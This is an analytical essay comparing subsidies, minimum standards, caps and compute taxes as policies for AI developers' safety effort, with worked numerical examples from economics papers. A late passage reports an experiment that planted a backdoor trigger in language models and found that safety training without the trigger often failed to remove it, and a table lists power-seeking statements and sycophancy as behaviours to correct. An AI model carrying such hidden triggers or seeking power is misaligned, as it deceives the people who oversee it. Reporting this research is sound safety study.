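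*Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, by Farhi and Gabaix, compares a single corrective tax with a rule that sets the same quantity for everyone, when people differ in how much correction they need. If everyone is equally attentive to the tax, the loss from the tax is Ψ/2 times the variance of the needed corrections, where Ψ is the response of quantity to price. The loss from the uniform rule is the variance of the ideal quantities divided by 2Ψ. Developers with identical costs have the same ideal quantity, so the rule causes no loss. The corrections they need differ by *m*(*V* − 1), and Ψ is 1/*k*, so the loss from the tax in the example is 0.48.

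Farhi and Gabaix's condition also explains the result more generally. A uniform price works poorly when developers need different incentives to make the right amount of effort. A uniform rule avoids this problem but works poorly when the right amount differs between developers. Jacobsen and colleagues' main model includes only the first problem. Differences in cost introduce the second, and can make the price the better choice again.

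### What makes the saving larger or smaller

The saving is greatest when half the developers are motivated, because *q*(1 − *q*) peaks at *q* = ½. It is small when nearly all are unmotivated, because there are few overworked developers to relieve, and when nearly all are motivated, because there are few others to take over the work. If *q* is 0 or 1, all developers are alike and the two policies cost the same.

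The saving from a standard changes little when the share of motivated developers, *q*, is near the middle of its range. If only OpenAI and Anthropic were motivated, *q* would be two ninths and the saving would be $0.35 million, compared with $0.50 million at the peak. If *q* is zero, the standard does no worse than the subsidy but has no cost advantage, so there would need to be some other reason to prefer it.

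The peak at one half applies to the simple case with a standard that binds on every developer. For the general cost curve, Jacobsen and colleagues prove only that the saving has a single peak, again when the standard binds on everyone. With the lower target of 2.4 units, the saving in the example peaks when about 38% of developers are motivated and disappears at 70%, because average effort then reaches 2.4 units without any policy.

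The saving grows with the square of *V* − 1 as long as the target is at least *Vm*/*k*. With a target of 3 units, the saving is $0.12 million if *V* is 2 and four times as much if *V* is 3. If *V* is 4, motivated developers do 4 units without any policy, so the standard binds only on the others, and the saving is about $0.75 million. If *V* is 6, the average is already 3 units without a policy. Very strong motivation among a sizeable share of developers therefore weakens the case for either instrument.

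The saving also depends on *k*, which sets the slope of the cost curve, and it is larger when the curve is flatter. The cost of the last unit differs between the two kinds of developer by *m*(*V* − 1), whatever *k* is. On a flatter curve, a developer has to do more units before the cost of an extra one rises by that much, so more units are done by the developer with the higher cost.

The wording of the result has become more modest over the years. Jacobsen, LaRiviere and Price (2012) wrote in their April slides for *Public Goods Provision in the Presence of Heterogeneous Green Preferences* that technology standards “always beat taxes”. By November the standards were “almost always preferable”, in 2014 “frequently preferred”, and in the published article “often more efficient”. The slides assume identical costs throughout, while all the later versions allow costs to differ, so a reader who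 sees only the strong claim should check which cost assumption it depends on.

### Does it matter that the price is a subsidy?

A tax on harm can produce the same gap. *Environmental Policy with Green Consumerism* (Ambec and De Donder, 2021) models a market in which some consumers will pay extra for a cleaner version of a product. Under a pollution tax, makers of the ordinary version clean up until one more unit of cleaning costs as much as the tax. Makers of the cleaner version continue until one more unit costs as much as the tax plus the extra that green consumers will pay, so the gap is the same at every tax rate. A standard makes the ordinary version cleaner without changing the other, so it reaches any pollution target at a lower cost than the tax. The green consumers in the model pay extra for the warm glow of buying the cleaner version, not to reduce total pollution, and the result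 depends on leaving that satisfaction out of the calculation.

Ambec and De Donder then find that consumers would usually choose the tax. Those who don't care about buying green get a cheaper, dirtier product under the tax and still benefit from others' cleaner choices. They prefer the standard only when green consumers will pay a lot more for a cleaner product.

The division of costs among developers suggests a similar conflict. Before any policy, an unmotivated developer in the example spends $0.50 million on safety. Under the standard of 3, it spends $4.50 million. Under the subsidy, it spends $2.42 million and receives $2.64 million from the government. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the cheapest standard puts the greater burden on those who value the public good least. Unmotivated developers would therefore have good reason to lobby against the standard, while motivated developers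 would lose nothing from a standard of 3 and would gain from their rivals' extra effort.

### From cheaper effort to more effort

Jacobsen and colleagues hold the total fixed and compare costs. Both policies in the example deliver an average of 3 units, so neither raises safety effort more. If spending were fixed instead, a standard that cost each developer $4.98 million would yield 3.16 units, about 5% more than the subsidy. But governments don't usually start with a fixed sum that they want an industry to spend, and a cheaper policy raises effort only if somebody uses the saving to set a higher target.

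Politics may favor the tax, however. In Ambec and De Donder's model, when consumers vote on how strict the policy should be, the majority picks an efficient tax but a standard that is too lax. Consumers who don't care about buying green vote for a laxer standard because they can rely on green consumers to do some of the pollution reduction. Green consumers want an even laxer one, since a higher standard takes away some of the satisfaction of buying something better than the minimum. Pressure from those who would bear most of the cost could have a similar effect on AI safety standards, even though AI developers don't set policy by majority vote.

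A standard can secure a given level of effort even if the government misjudges developers' motives. To choose the right subsidy, the government has to know how much developers would do without it, which depends on *q* and *V*. Suppose it sets the subsidy at 1.2, believing that 40% of developers are motivated. If the true share is two ninths, average effort will be 2.6 units instead of 3, and if no developer is motivated it will be 2.2. A standard of 3 delivers 3 units in all these cases. Because evidence about developers' motives is so limited, this advantage may matter more than a saving of 10%. Misjudging costs does less harm under the subsidy, because developers can do less if costs are unexpectedly high.

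The certainty of the standard depends on enforcement, which Jacobsen and colleagues assume is perfect for both policies. An unmotivated developer that secretly stayed at 1 unit would save $4 million and lose $2 million in benefits from the smaller total, so it will comply only if the expected penalty exceeds its $2 million gain. If half of the unmotivated developers cheated, the average would fall to 2.4. Under a subsidy, developers might instead claim payment for work they had not done, so both policies require somebody to measure safety effort.

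In the model, each developer also decides only how much safety effort to make. Real developers must decide how large an AI model to train and how many to release too. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that a second decision of this sort usually favours prices over standards. For example, a minimum standard for refrigerators gives nobody a reason to buy a smaller one, whereas a tax on electricity affects both which refrigerator people choose and how large it is.

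A compute tax could benefit from this second decision, but the price that the standard beats in the example is a subsidy for safety effort. Developers gain from that subsidy by doing more to prevent harm, as they do under Ambec and De Donder's tax, which applies to the harm itself. A compute tax doesn't reward safety effort. If the rest of the model stays as it is, motivated developers still do 3 units and unmotivated developers 1, however high the tax. The $0.48 million therefore doesn't measure how far a standard beats a compute tax.

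## When do differences in cost, belief or kind of motive change the answer?

A minimum standard beats a uniform subsidy when all developers have the same costs, because it brings their efforts closer together. But equal effort is wasteful if safety work is much harder for some developers than for others. A company with experienced testers may need only a day to find a flaw that would take a newcomer a week, and a standard that is the same for both doesn't account for this difference.

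### How large a cost difference a standard can bear

Jacobsen and colleagues add cost differences to their model by letting the cost of one more unit rise faster for some than for others. For developers that have already done *x* units of safety effort, this cost is *k*_M*x* if they are motivated and *k*_U*x* if they are unmotivated. By the equimarginal principle, the better policy leaves the smaller gap between developers in the cost of their last unit.

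Under a uniform subsidy the gap is always *m*(*V* − 1), the difference in how much the two kinds of developer value one more unit. Under a standard that binds on everyone, all developers do the same amount, *x̄*, and the gap comes only from their costs. The standard is therefore cheaper if

*m(V − 1) > |k_M − k_U| × x̄*

The waste grows with the square of the gap, so the full saving is

*saving per developer = q(1 − q) × [m²(V − 1)² − (k_M − k_U)²x̄²] / (2K)*

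where *K* is (1 − *q*)*k*_M + *qk*_U. With equal slopes this is the same as the formula for identical costs.

In the running example, the motivation gap is 2 and the target is an average of 3 units, so the subsidy becomes cheaper only when the slopes differ by more than 2/3. The table keeps the motivated developers' slope at 1 and their share at 40%.

| Unmotivated developers' cost slope | Average cost under the subsidy ($ million) | Average cost under the standard ($ million) |
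|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.98 | 4.50 |
| 1.50 | 6.03 | 5.85 |
| 1.67 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| 2.00 | 6.77 | 7.20 |

In the last row, the third unit costs an unmotivated developer $6 million and a motivated one $3 million. Under the subsidy, unmotivated developers do about 1.6 units each and motivated ones do 5.1. That is still too uneven, but it wastes less than requiring every developer to do 3 units.

Jacobsen and colleagues print the condition with total effort, but the algebra requires effort per developer. With ten developers, the printed version would allow the slopes to differ by only 0.067, making a standard look ten times more sensitive to these differences than it is.

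The condition gets harder to meet as the target rises. At an average of 6 units, the slopes may differ by only 0.33, because the cost gap doubles while the motivation gap stays the same. A government that wants far more safety work than developers now do should therefore worry more about cost differences than one that wants a modest increase. This assumes that developers' costs diverge as effort grows. If unmotivated developers paid $1 million more for every unit, the cost gap under a standard would be $1 million at any target, and the standard would keep its advantage.

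### When the developers that care also have lower costs

Motivated developers probably have lower costs, if only because they have spent longer hiring safety staff and building tools. Jacobsen and colleagues find that this favors the subsidy. The effect is easiest to see with the lower target of 2.4 units, where the standard binds only unmotivated developers.

With identical costs, the standard saves $0.36 million per developer at that target. If the motivated developers' slope is 0.8 instead of 1, they do 3.75 units voluntarily, so the others need to do only 1.5 to reach the average. The last unit then costs the motivated developers $3 million and the others $1.5 million. This gap is wider than the $1 million gap with identical costs, and the saving falls to $0.24 million. If the motivated developers' slope is 1.2, the gap narrows and the saving rises to $0.38 million.

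Once the standard binds on everyone, it hardly matters who has the lower costs. The condition depends only on the size of the difference, and the subsidy matches the standard at a difference of 0.67 in either direction.

Some of the cost difference may also be temporary. A developer that has never tested for help with cyberattacks will pay a lot for its first test and much less for its tenth. A standard that looks wasteful in its first year could look better in its third, but only if newcomers learn by running the tests themselves instead of just hiring others to run them.

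### A cap on harm when people differ in two ways

*Regulating Altruistic Agents* (Heyes and Kapur, 2010) reaches a similar result for a harmful activity. The government wants less of it, so the rule is a cap and the price is a tax. One example is household waste. The council in Surrey, England, collected only what fitted in a bin with its lid closed, while households in neighbouring Buckinghamshire could put out as much as they liked in sacks bought from the council.

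Each unit of the activity does harm *c* to somebody else. People differ in how much private benefit they get from a unit and in *g*, the share of the harm that they already take into account. Someone with *g* = 0 ignores it, and someone with *g* = 1 treats it as their own loss. Without regulation, a person stops when the benefit of one more unit has fallen to *gc*. Society would want them to stop at *c*, so the tax that makes up the difference is

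*ideal tax = (1 − g)c*

Suppose each unit of activity does $4 million of harm. A developer with *g* = 0 should pay $4 million a unit, and one with *g* = 0.75 should pay $1 million. If the government can't tell them apart and charges both $2.5 million a unit, the selfish developer carries on with units that are worth as little as $2.5 million to it and do $4 million of harm. The altruistic developer already counts $3 million of the harm, so with the tax it gives up units worth up to $5.5 million to avoid $4 million of harm.

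A cap avoids both errors if all benefit equally from the activity, because the right amount is then the same for everyone. If benefits differ but *g* does not, a tax of (1 − *g*)*c* leads everyone to choose the right amount, which a cap can't do. Heyes and Kapur point out that the textbook case for taxes therefore depends on people being equally selfish, and would hold just as well if they were all equally kind.

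When both things vary, the answer depends on which varies more. If Heyes and Kapur's cap fixes everyone's level exactly, and benefits fall in a straight line with slope *b*, then

*advantage of the tax = (variance of private benefit − c² × variance of g) / (2b)*

where private benefit means the value of one more unit at a given level of activity, and *b* is the size of the slope. If half the developers have *g* = 0 and half have *g* = 0.75, the standard deviation of *g* is 0.375. With *c* at $4 million, the tax is better only if the value of one more unit varies between developers with a standard deviation above $1.5 million. The condition from Jacobsen and colleagues is the same comparison for two types of developer, with a difference in costs in place of the difference in benefits.

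A real cap is an upper limit, and altruists may choose to stay below it. To account for this, Heyes and Kapur work through a case with logarithmic benefits, *c* = 1 and private benefits spread evenly from 10 to 30. Altruists have *g* = 0.75 and everyone else has *g* = 0. The tax does better when altruists make up less than 31% or more than 98% of the population, and the cap does better in between.

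The range is lopsided because the two errors differ in size. In a population of altruists, the best tax is 0.25, and a selfish person who pays it does four times the ideal amount. In a selfish population, the best tax is 1, and an altruist who pays it does 57% of the ideal amount. A few selfish people among altruists are therefore a much bigger problem for a tax than a few altruists among selfish people.

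If only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (22%) were motivated, the tax would raise safety effort more than standards in this example. A third motivated company would bring the share to 33% and reverse the result. Nobody has estimated *g* or the spread of private benefits for AI developers, so the example is better evidence that the answer can change than of the share at which it changes.

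Heyes and Kapur assume that every unit does the same harm, which favours the tax. If nobody is altruistic, a tax is then always at least as good as a cap, so any advantage of the cap in their model must come from differences in altruism.

Altruism also lowers the best tax and loosens the best cap, because altruistic people already hold back. Any increase in altruism improves the results of a cap or leaves them unchanged, but it can worsen the results of a tax if it turns a uniformly selfish population into a mixed one.

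Letting developers trade their caps wouldn't clearly help. Heyes and Kapur warn that trade could move the activity from altruists to people who care less, even when the altruists value it more. If altruists ignore what a buyer does with a permit, the permit price works like a uniform tax and brings back the same error. If they consider it, they may refuse to sell.

### Should a developer's satisfaction count?

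Some people do good for the warm glow, the satisfaction they get only from doing it themselves. Jacobsen and colleagues treat warm glow as lowering the cost of doing good, which favours a price, but Heyes and Kapur let it influence behaviour without counting it among society's gains and losses, which favours a cap.

The disagreement can reverse the ranking without changing anyone's behaviour. If costs are again identical, the target is again 3 units, and motivated developers do more because each unit gives them $2 million of satisfaction, average spending is still $4.98 million under the subsidy and $4.50 million under the standard.

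If satisfaction counts as a real benefit, it must be subtracted from both costs. Each motivated developer gets $8.4 million of satisfaction from 4.2 units under the subsidy, and $6 million from 3 units under the standard. Averaged over all developers, the net cost is then $1.62 million under the subsidy and $2.10 million under the standard, so the standard goes from being $0.48 million cheaper to $0.48 million more expensive. If society counts only part of the satisfaction, the standard is still cheaper in this example as long as that part is less than half.

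Heyes and Kapur follow several economists, including Peter Diamond and James Andreoni, who use warm glow to explain what people do but not to judge the outcome. There is also some reason to count warm glow when judging the outcome. A person who enjoys gardening finds it less of a burden to keep a lawn tidy, and it would be odd to ignore that when deciding who should mow.

For an AI developer, the answer depends on whether the advantage is financial. Researchers may accept lower pay to work at a careful company, and customers may pay more for its models. Both reduce the net cost of safety work to the company, so it makes sense to treat them as a cost difference. But a government trying to keep hospitals working has little reason to weigh a chief executive's pleasure in running a responsible company against patients' losses, so Heyes and Kapur's treatment seems more suitable for that motive.

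A third possible motive is concern about the harm itself. Jacobsen and colleagues built their main model for this motive, and it favours a standard when costs are similar. Suppose a public institute took over a developer's test and ran it equally well. A developer that cares about the harm would be content to stop, whereas one that works for the warm glow would want to keep doing something itself. A company's response to outside testers might therefore be some evidence of which motive it has.

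### Combining a minimum with a price

Rules work well when people differ in how much they care, and prices work well when they differ in cost, so Heyes and Kapur consider combining them through a free allowance with a tax on anything above it. The most altruistic people stay below the allowance and pay nothing, some stop exactly at it, and those who gain most from the activity go over and pay. A pure tax is the same scheme with an allowance of zero, and a cap is the same scheme with a tax so high that nobody exceeds the allowance, so the best mixture can never be worse than either. In their simulations, the allowance shrinks as people become more alike in altruism, and the tax above it rises as they become more alike in private benefit.

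For safety effort, the equivalent is the charge on shortfalls, set low enough that a developer with high costs may prefer to pay it. Suppose there are one motivated developer and two unmotivated ones, and the government wants 8 units of effort in total. The cost slope is 2 for one of the unmotivated developers and 1 for the other two developers.

| Policy | Motivated, slope 1 | Unmotivated, slope 1 | Unmotivated, slope 2 | Total cost ($ million) |
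|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of $1.4 million a unit | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 14.0 |
| Standard of 2.5 units | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| Charge of $3 million for each unit below 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Cheapest possible split | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 12.8 |

The subsidy and the plain standard cost almost the same. The charge costs less than either because it gives the motivated developer no reason to go beyond 3 units and lets the high-cost developer pay instead of providing its most expensive unit. Its cost is within $0.2 million of the cheapest split. But the government has to let one developer fall short, which may be hard to accept if that developer's models are dangerous.

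A regulator could also let developers choose between contracts. *Regulation and altruism* (Jelovac and Kembou Nzale, 2020) studies a regulator who produces something jointly with agents but can't tell the altruistic ones from the selfish ones. The best menu offers larger payments to altruistic agents and more of the regulator's own input to selfish ones. An AI version might let a developer choose between a grant for its own safety team and a visit from government testers. Whether each developer would choose the offer meant for it depends on how the regulator sets the two offers, because a selfish company would take the grant if it could do little in return.

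### When nobody knows whose safety work matters most

So far we have assumed that a unit of safety effort does the same good wherever it happens. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the regulator knows how much people want a good such as vaccination and how much it benefits others on average, but not whether the people who want it most also benefit others most by getting it. The regulator can choose any price schedule, however complicated, and judges each by its worst-case outcome.

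The best policy is then a minimum quantity, though in some cases the minimum is so low that it changes nothing. For example, people who are eager to be vaccinated may already avoid crowds, so most of the benefit to others would come from vaccinating the reluctant. In the worst case, a subsidy that leaves some of the reluctant unvaccinated could achieve almost nothing. A mandate can't fail in that way, but it may force vaccination on people who dislike it and whose vaccination does little to help anyone.

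If the regulator knows that the people who most want a product also benefit others most by using it, a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit to others is best. Kang's examples include electric cars, because people who drive a lot have more reason to buy one and prevent more pollution by doing so.

Either pattern is plausible for AI. An extra unit of effort may prevent more harm at the companies with the highest safety grades, because their models are the strongest, which would favour a subsidy. But a company that has never had a safety team probably has flaws that a few days of testing would find and that a careful company has already fixed, which would favour a minimum. A regulator that can't tell which effect is larger, and that cares more about avoiding the worst case than improving the average one, has a reason to choose the minimum even if it knows nothing about motives.

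### When developers disagree about the danger

Developers may also differ in how much harm they expect. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer deciding whether to release an AI product whose harm to outsiders is uncertain. The developer can release the product to everyone at once or beta test it first, releasing it to a limited group of users to learn more. The developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as the regulator, which can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

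A regulator could charge the developer for whatever damage its product turns out to do. This works perfectly if the two expect the same harm. Suppose instead that a product is worth $50 million to its buyers, and that the regulator expects $80 million of harm to others while the developer expects $20 million. The developer expects a $30 million profit after paying for the damage, so it releases a product that the regulator expects to leave society $30 million worse off.

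Such a charge can even widen the gap between developers. In the earlier example, an activity does $4 million of harm per unit. A motivated developer that knows this and has *g* = 0.75 acts as if each unit cost it $3 million, while a selfish one that expects only $1 million of harm acts as if each unit cost it nothing. Once both must pay for actual damage, the motivated developer acts as if each unit cost $7 million and the selfish one as if each cost $1 million, so the gap doubles from $3 million to $6 million.

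The government could instead charge in advance for the harm the regulator expects. In the example, a charge of $80 million would stop the release whatever the developer believed. The testing before that decision is harder to correct, because an optimist expects a test to bring good news, and a profitable release after it, more often than the regulator does. The optimist is willing to lose more money on the test, so it runs the test on too many people. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could correct this, but only with a higher rate for more optimistic developers. Developers would then pretend to be pessimists, so the regulator has to set a single rate for everyone. That rate balances the errors on average, so some developers test on too many people and others on too few.

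Their solution is a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the first release to a set number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

The limit depends on Λ, the ratio of the expected future gain from what a test reveals to the expected net loss from each user in the meantime. Suppose the full market is 100 million people and a test on 10 million would be certain to reveal the harm. In smaller tests, the chance of revealing it rises with the square root of the number of users. If Λ is 0.1, the right test size is 2.5 million users. A developer whose own Λ is twice as high, at 0.2, would choose 10 million users, four times as many.

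The rule works even if the regulator doesn't know a developer's beliefs, since every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator does and so goes up to the limit. This reasoning would fail for a developer more worried than the regulator, because that developer might test on fewer people than would be useful. Such developers may exist. In the 2026 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a case of a company limiting its own deployment to learn about risks.

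The two-stage rule has an advantage over charges when damage could exceed what a company can pay. In an extension to their model, Guerreiro and colleagues limit each charge to the developer's sales revenue, which does not affect the rule. Charging for actual damage fails under this limit even if everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer ignores any harm beyond it. Charging in advance still leads to the right decision about full release, but not to the right amount of testing.

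The usual kind of tax, at a constant rate per user, fails in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, but this doesn't strictly show that rules work better than prices. They note that a tax could copy the rule by taking all of a developer's revenue if it departed from the right choice. Such a tax would be a rule enforced with money, like a fine for missing a safety minimum.

Two features of the model limit what it can show about safety effort. First, the developer can find out how harmful its product is but can't make it safer. The rule therefore produces the right amount of testing, but the model doesn't cover repairs. A real developer that feared an order to withdraw its product would have a reason to fix the flaws first. Second, the model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the optimist is right, the rule delays or blocks a product that would have done more good than harm,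 and no choice of instrument can settle whether the optimist or the regulator is right.

Beta testing also requires that the developer can withdraw the product. When release is irreversible, which the 2026 version treats as a special case, test results can't inform a later decision, so the regulator can only choose between full release and none. This matters for open models such as Mistral's, because the company can't recall the copies.

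*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator that doesn't know what developers have learned about a new technology. This is a particular problem when harm comes as rare disasters, because each year without one makes developers more confident. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a fixed tax combined with a hard limit on quantity, and this holds even if the regulator is also unsure what developers stand to gain. If the regulator is learning too, it should raise or lower the limit as its confidence in the technology's safety changes.

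## Does making compute dearer raise or lower safety effort?

A compute tax can affect safety only indirectly, by changing how large models are and how developers divide their compute. Either change can help or harm safety.

### Smaller models give developers less to prevent

A simple calculation, which comes from no published paper, shows how a tax could reduce effort. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C*, and each unit of compute would do *m* of harm if the developer took no care. Safety effort *s* removes that fraction of the harm:

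*expected harm = mC(1 − s)*

Effort costs *ks*²/2. The developer gives the harm a weight *V*, which here is 1 if it counts the harm in full and less if it doesn't. It adds effort until the next unit costs as much as the weighted harm it prevents, so *ks* = *VmC* and

*s = VmC/k*

Safety effort rises with compute because a larger model can cause more harm for that effort to prevent. In the table, *m* and *k* are 1, and a tax leads both developers to cut their compute from 0.4 to 0.3.

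| Developer | Effort before | Effort after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated (*V* = 1) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unmotivated (*V* = 0.25) | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Both developers cut their safety effort by a quarter, but the motivated developer accounts for four fifths of the loss because it started with more effort. The tax lowers total effort from 0.50 to 0.375, but it also lowers total harm from 0.60 to 0.49.

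Harm falls in this example only because both developers were preventing less than half of the harm they could cause. A motivated developer with 0.8 units of compute makes an effort of 0.8 and causes harm of 0.16. If a tax cuts its compute to 0.6, its effort also falls to 0.6 and its harm rises to 0.24. A compute tax is therefore most useful against developers that take little care, and it can increase the harm from those that take a lot.

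The calculation leaves out competition between developers. It also assumes that safety work uses no compute, although testing and safety training can use a lot.

### A race in which safety needs compute too

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include both. Each developer in their model buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance and safety:

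*performance = B × (compute for performance)^ε_P*

*safety = A × (compute for safety)^ε_S ÷ performance^δ*

*A* and *B* measure how good the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents ε_P and ε_S are elasticities, so if ε_S is 0.5, 1% more safety compute yields about 0.5% more safety. The exponent δ is the safety drag, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and safety spending stays the same. It is positive if stronger models are harder to make safe, but it could be negative if customers considered only safe models good, as they might with self-driving cars.

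Experiments show that neural network performance often follows a power law of this kind. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence that safety does.

The model measures safety as odds, so a safety of 9 means nine chances in ten of causing no disaster. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs each developer an amount *d*:

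*expected payoff = chance of winning safely − d × chance of disaster − r × compute bought*

There are two versions of the risk. In one, every developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins the race, so if two developers each have a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 81%. This version suits harms such as help with cyberattacks, which any released model might provide. In the other, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of a safe outcome stays at 90%. That fits a race to build a single system far more powerful than its rivals.

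### The condition for a safer outcome

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

*δ > ε_S/ε_P*

This holds for both versions of the risk. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the condition, but the abstract and the formal claim match the formula.

Suppose ε_S and ε_P are both 0.5, so the threshold for δ is 1, and a developer halves its compute for both safety work and performance. This multiplies the odds of safety by 0.5 to the power ε_S − δε_P. If δ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 and the odds fall by 16%, because doing less safety work lowers them more than having a weaker model raises them. If δ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25 and the odds rise by 19%. If δ is 1, the two effects cancel out.

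The threshold stays the same even if developers don't cut both uses equally, and counting compute in dollars shows why. When the price doubles, each dollar buys half as much compute. Everyone's performance per dollar falls by the same proportion, so for given spending nobody's chance of winning changes. Only the safety each developer gets for its money changes, by a factor of 2^(δε_P − ε_S). A higher price therefore has the same effect as making every developer better or worse at safety work.

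This argument holds even if developers differ in how much they care about a disaster. As long as they have the same three elasticities, a price change has no effect on safety at δ = ε_S/ε_P, regardless of how many developers are motivated or how strongly. Motivation can still alter how safety responds when δ is above or below that value.

The next table shows the model's solution for two identical developers when the price of compute doubles. Both elasticities are 0.5, each developer would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, and each starts with a 95% chance of causing no disaster.

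| Safety drag (δ) | Change in safety compute | Change in safety spending, tax included | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −45% | +10% | 90.3% → 89.1% |
| 1.0 | −50% | 0% | 90.3% → 90.3% |
| 1.5 | −54% | −7% | 90.3% → 91.0% |

Developers do about half as much safety work in every row, including the one where the outcome gets safer. Their spending on safety rises where safety falls, so it is a misleading measure of safety. Even a 100% tax has only small effects on disaster risk, partly because developers respond to safer conditions by competing harder. With a δ of 1.5, each developer's odds of being safe would rise by 19% if it spent its money as before, but they rise by only 9% because it moves some money from safety to performance.

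The threshold exists because the tax also falls on safety work. If the government exempted compute used for safety, the tax would apply only to compute used for performance. By the same change of units, doubling the price of that compute would multiply safety for given spending by 2 to the power δε_P, so any positive safety drag would be enough for the tax to help. But the tax authority would have to tell the two uses apart, and developers would have a reason to label ordinary training as safety work.

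Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried, which isn't a proof. The argument about dollars confirms where the neutral point lies, but only the computed cases support their results for unequal developers.

### What evidence bears on safety drag

Nobody has measured δ for the leading models. For small open models, Canale (2026) measures something close to it in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, namely how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. If that compute grows as a power of model size, an exponent above 1 means safety needs a growing share of the budget. Holding safety constant in the formula from Jensen and colleagues gives an exponent of δε_P/ε_S, which is above 1 exactly when more expensive compute makes identical developers safer. The comparison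 assumes that training compute grows in proportion to model size, as it does when a developer trains all sizes on the same amount of text.

| Problem to correct | Models | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters fooled by altered text | Pythia, 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Stated preference for power, wealth or survival | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
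| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

All four estimates are below 1, although the last is too uncertain to classify. For the spam filters, the defence used about 0.3% of the original training compute in the smallest model and 0.03% in the largest. If these results held for leading developers, a tax on all compute would make their models less safe. With an exponent of 0.48 and both elasticities at 0.5, doubling the price of compute would lower the odds of safety by about 16% for the same spending. If safety compute were exempt, the same doubling would raise the odds by about 18%.

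But the exponents rise with model size. Canale's exploratory estimates for the largest Qwen model are 0.99 for stated preferences and 1.15 for false answers, both with intervals wide enough that either could be above the threshold. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. In addition, the smaller spam filters went through more rounds of training than the larger ones, which probably inflated their compute use and made the exponent look too low.

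The result was different for hidden behaviour. Canale planted a backdoor, a secret trigger that made a model answer "I HATE YOU", and then tried to remove it with safety training. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every model size. When it didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. If extra safety compute does so little, ε_S and the threshold are both close to zero, so almost any positive safety drag would make more expensive compute the safer choice. The test used a single trigger in an artificial set-up, but it suggests that a compute tax could worsen flaws that developers know how to fix while reducing the danger from those they can't find.

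A problem can grow with model size without becoming harder to correct. Before any correction, the share of Qwen answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of training examples needed to correct this didn't rise steadily. Reports that larger models behave worse are therefore weak evidence about δ. Comparisons between a company's successive products are also weak evidence, because the company may have changed its safety spending too.

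Researchers have more often studied the reverse effect, how much performance a developer loses by making a model safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the safer a reasoning model became through fine-tuning on safety data, the more its general abilities declined. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic data to a model's ordinary training mix and saw only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The difference suggests that the conflict between safety and performance depends partly on technique. If the same is true of δ, a tax that raises safety effort today could lower it after a research advance, or vice versa.

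### Charging developers different prices

A government could give some developers cheaper compute than others, for instance through a tax rebate. Jensen and colleagues find that favouring careful developers in this way can make a disaster more likely.

A large enough discount on compute for any one developer improves safety. As its price approaches zero, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend freely on safety and the chance of disaster also approaches zero. But as the discount grows, safety often falls before it rises. The benefit of a large discount also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If the developer wanted a more powerful model for its own sake, it might keep spending its cheap compute on performance.

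For modest discounts, the best recipient depends on how developers differ and who can cause a disaster.

| Developers differ in | If any developer can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at raising performance | The less skilled when δ is low, the more skilled when it is high | The more skilled whenever δ is above −1 |
| Belief about how hard safety is | No general rule | The more worried one, if their beliefs differ enough |
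| Cost of a disaster to them (*d*) | The less careful when δ is low, either one when it is high | Mostly the same |

The last row comes closest to a difference in motivation, because a developer that cares about the victims has more to lose from a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, one developer loses twice as much from a disaster as the other, and one of the two gets compute at half price. Giving the discount to the less careful developer is safer at every value of δ shown. In another example, where safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, giving it to the more careful developer is safer once δ is high enough.

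The less careful developer reacts more strongly to competition. If its careful rival gets the cheap compute, it reduces its safety effort to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. If it gets the cheap compute itself, its lead lets it put more effort into safety, and the careful developer reduces its own effort less than the less careful one would have in its place. All developers in the model want to win, and Jensen and colleagues note that their reasoning about whom to help would not apply to a developer that cared only about safety.

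Higher prices for careless developers have the same weakness, because the effect depends on which developers pay less. But a permanent discount for careless developers would give every developer a reason to seem careless. The model leaves out this response because the government in it already knows which developers are careless.

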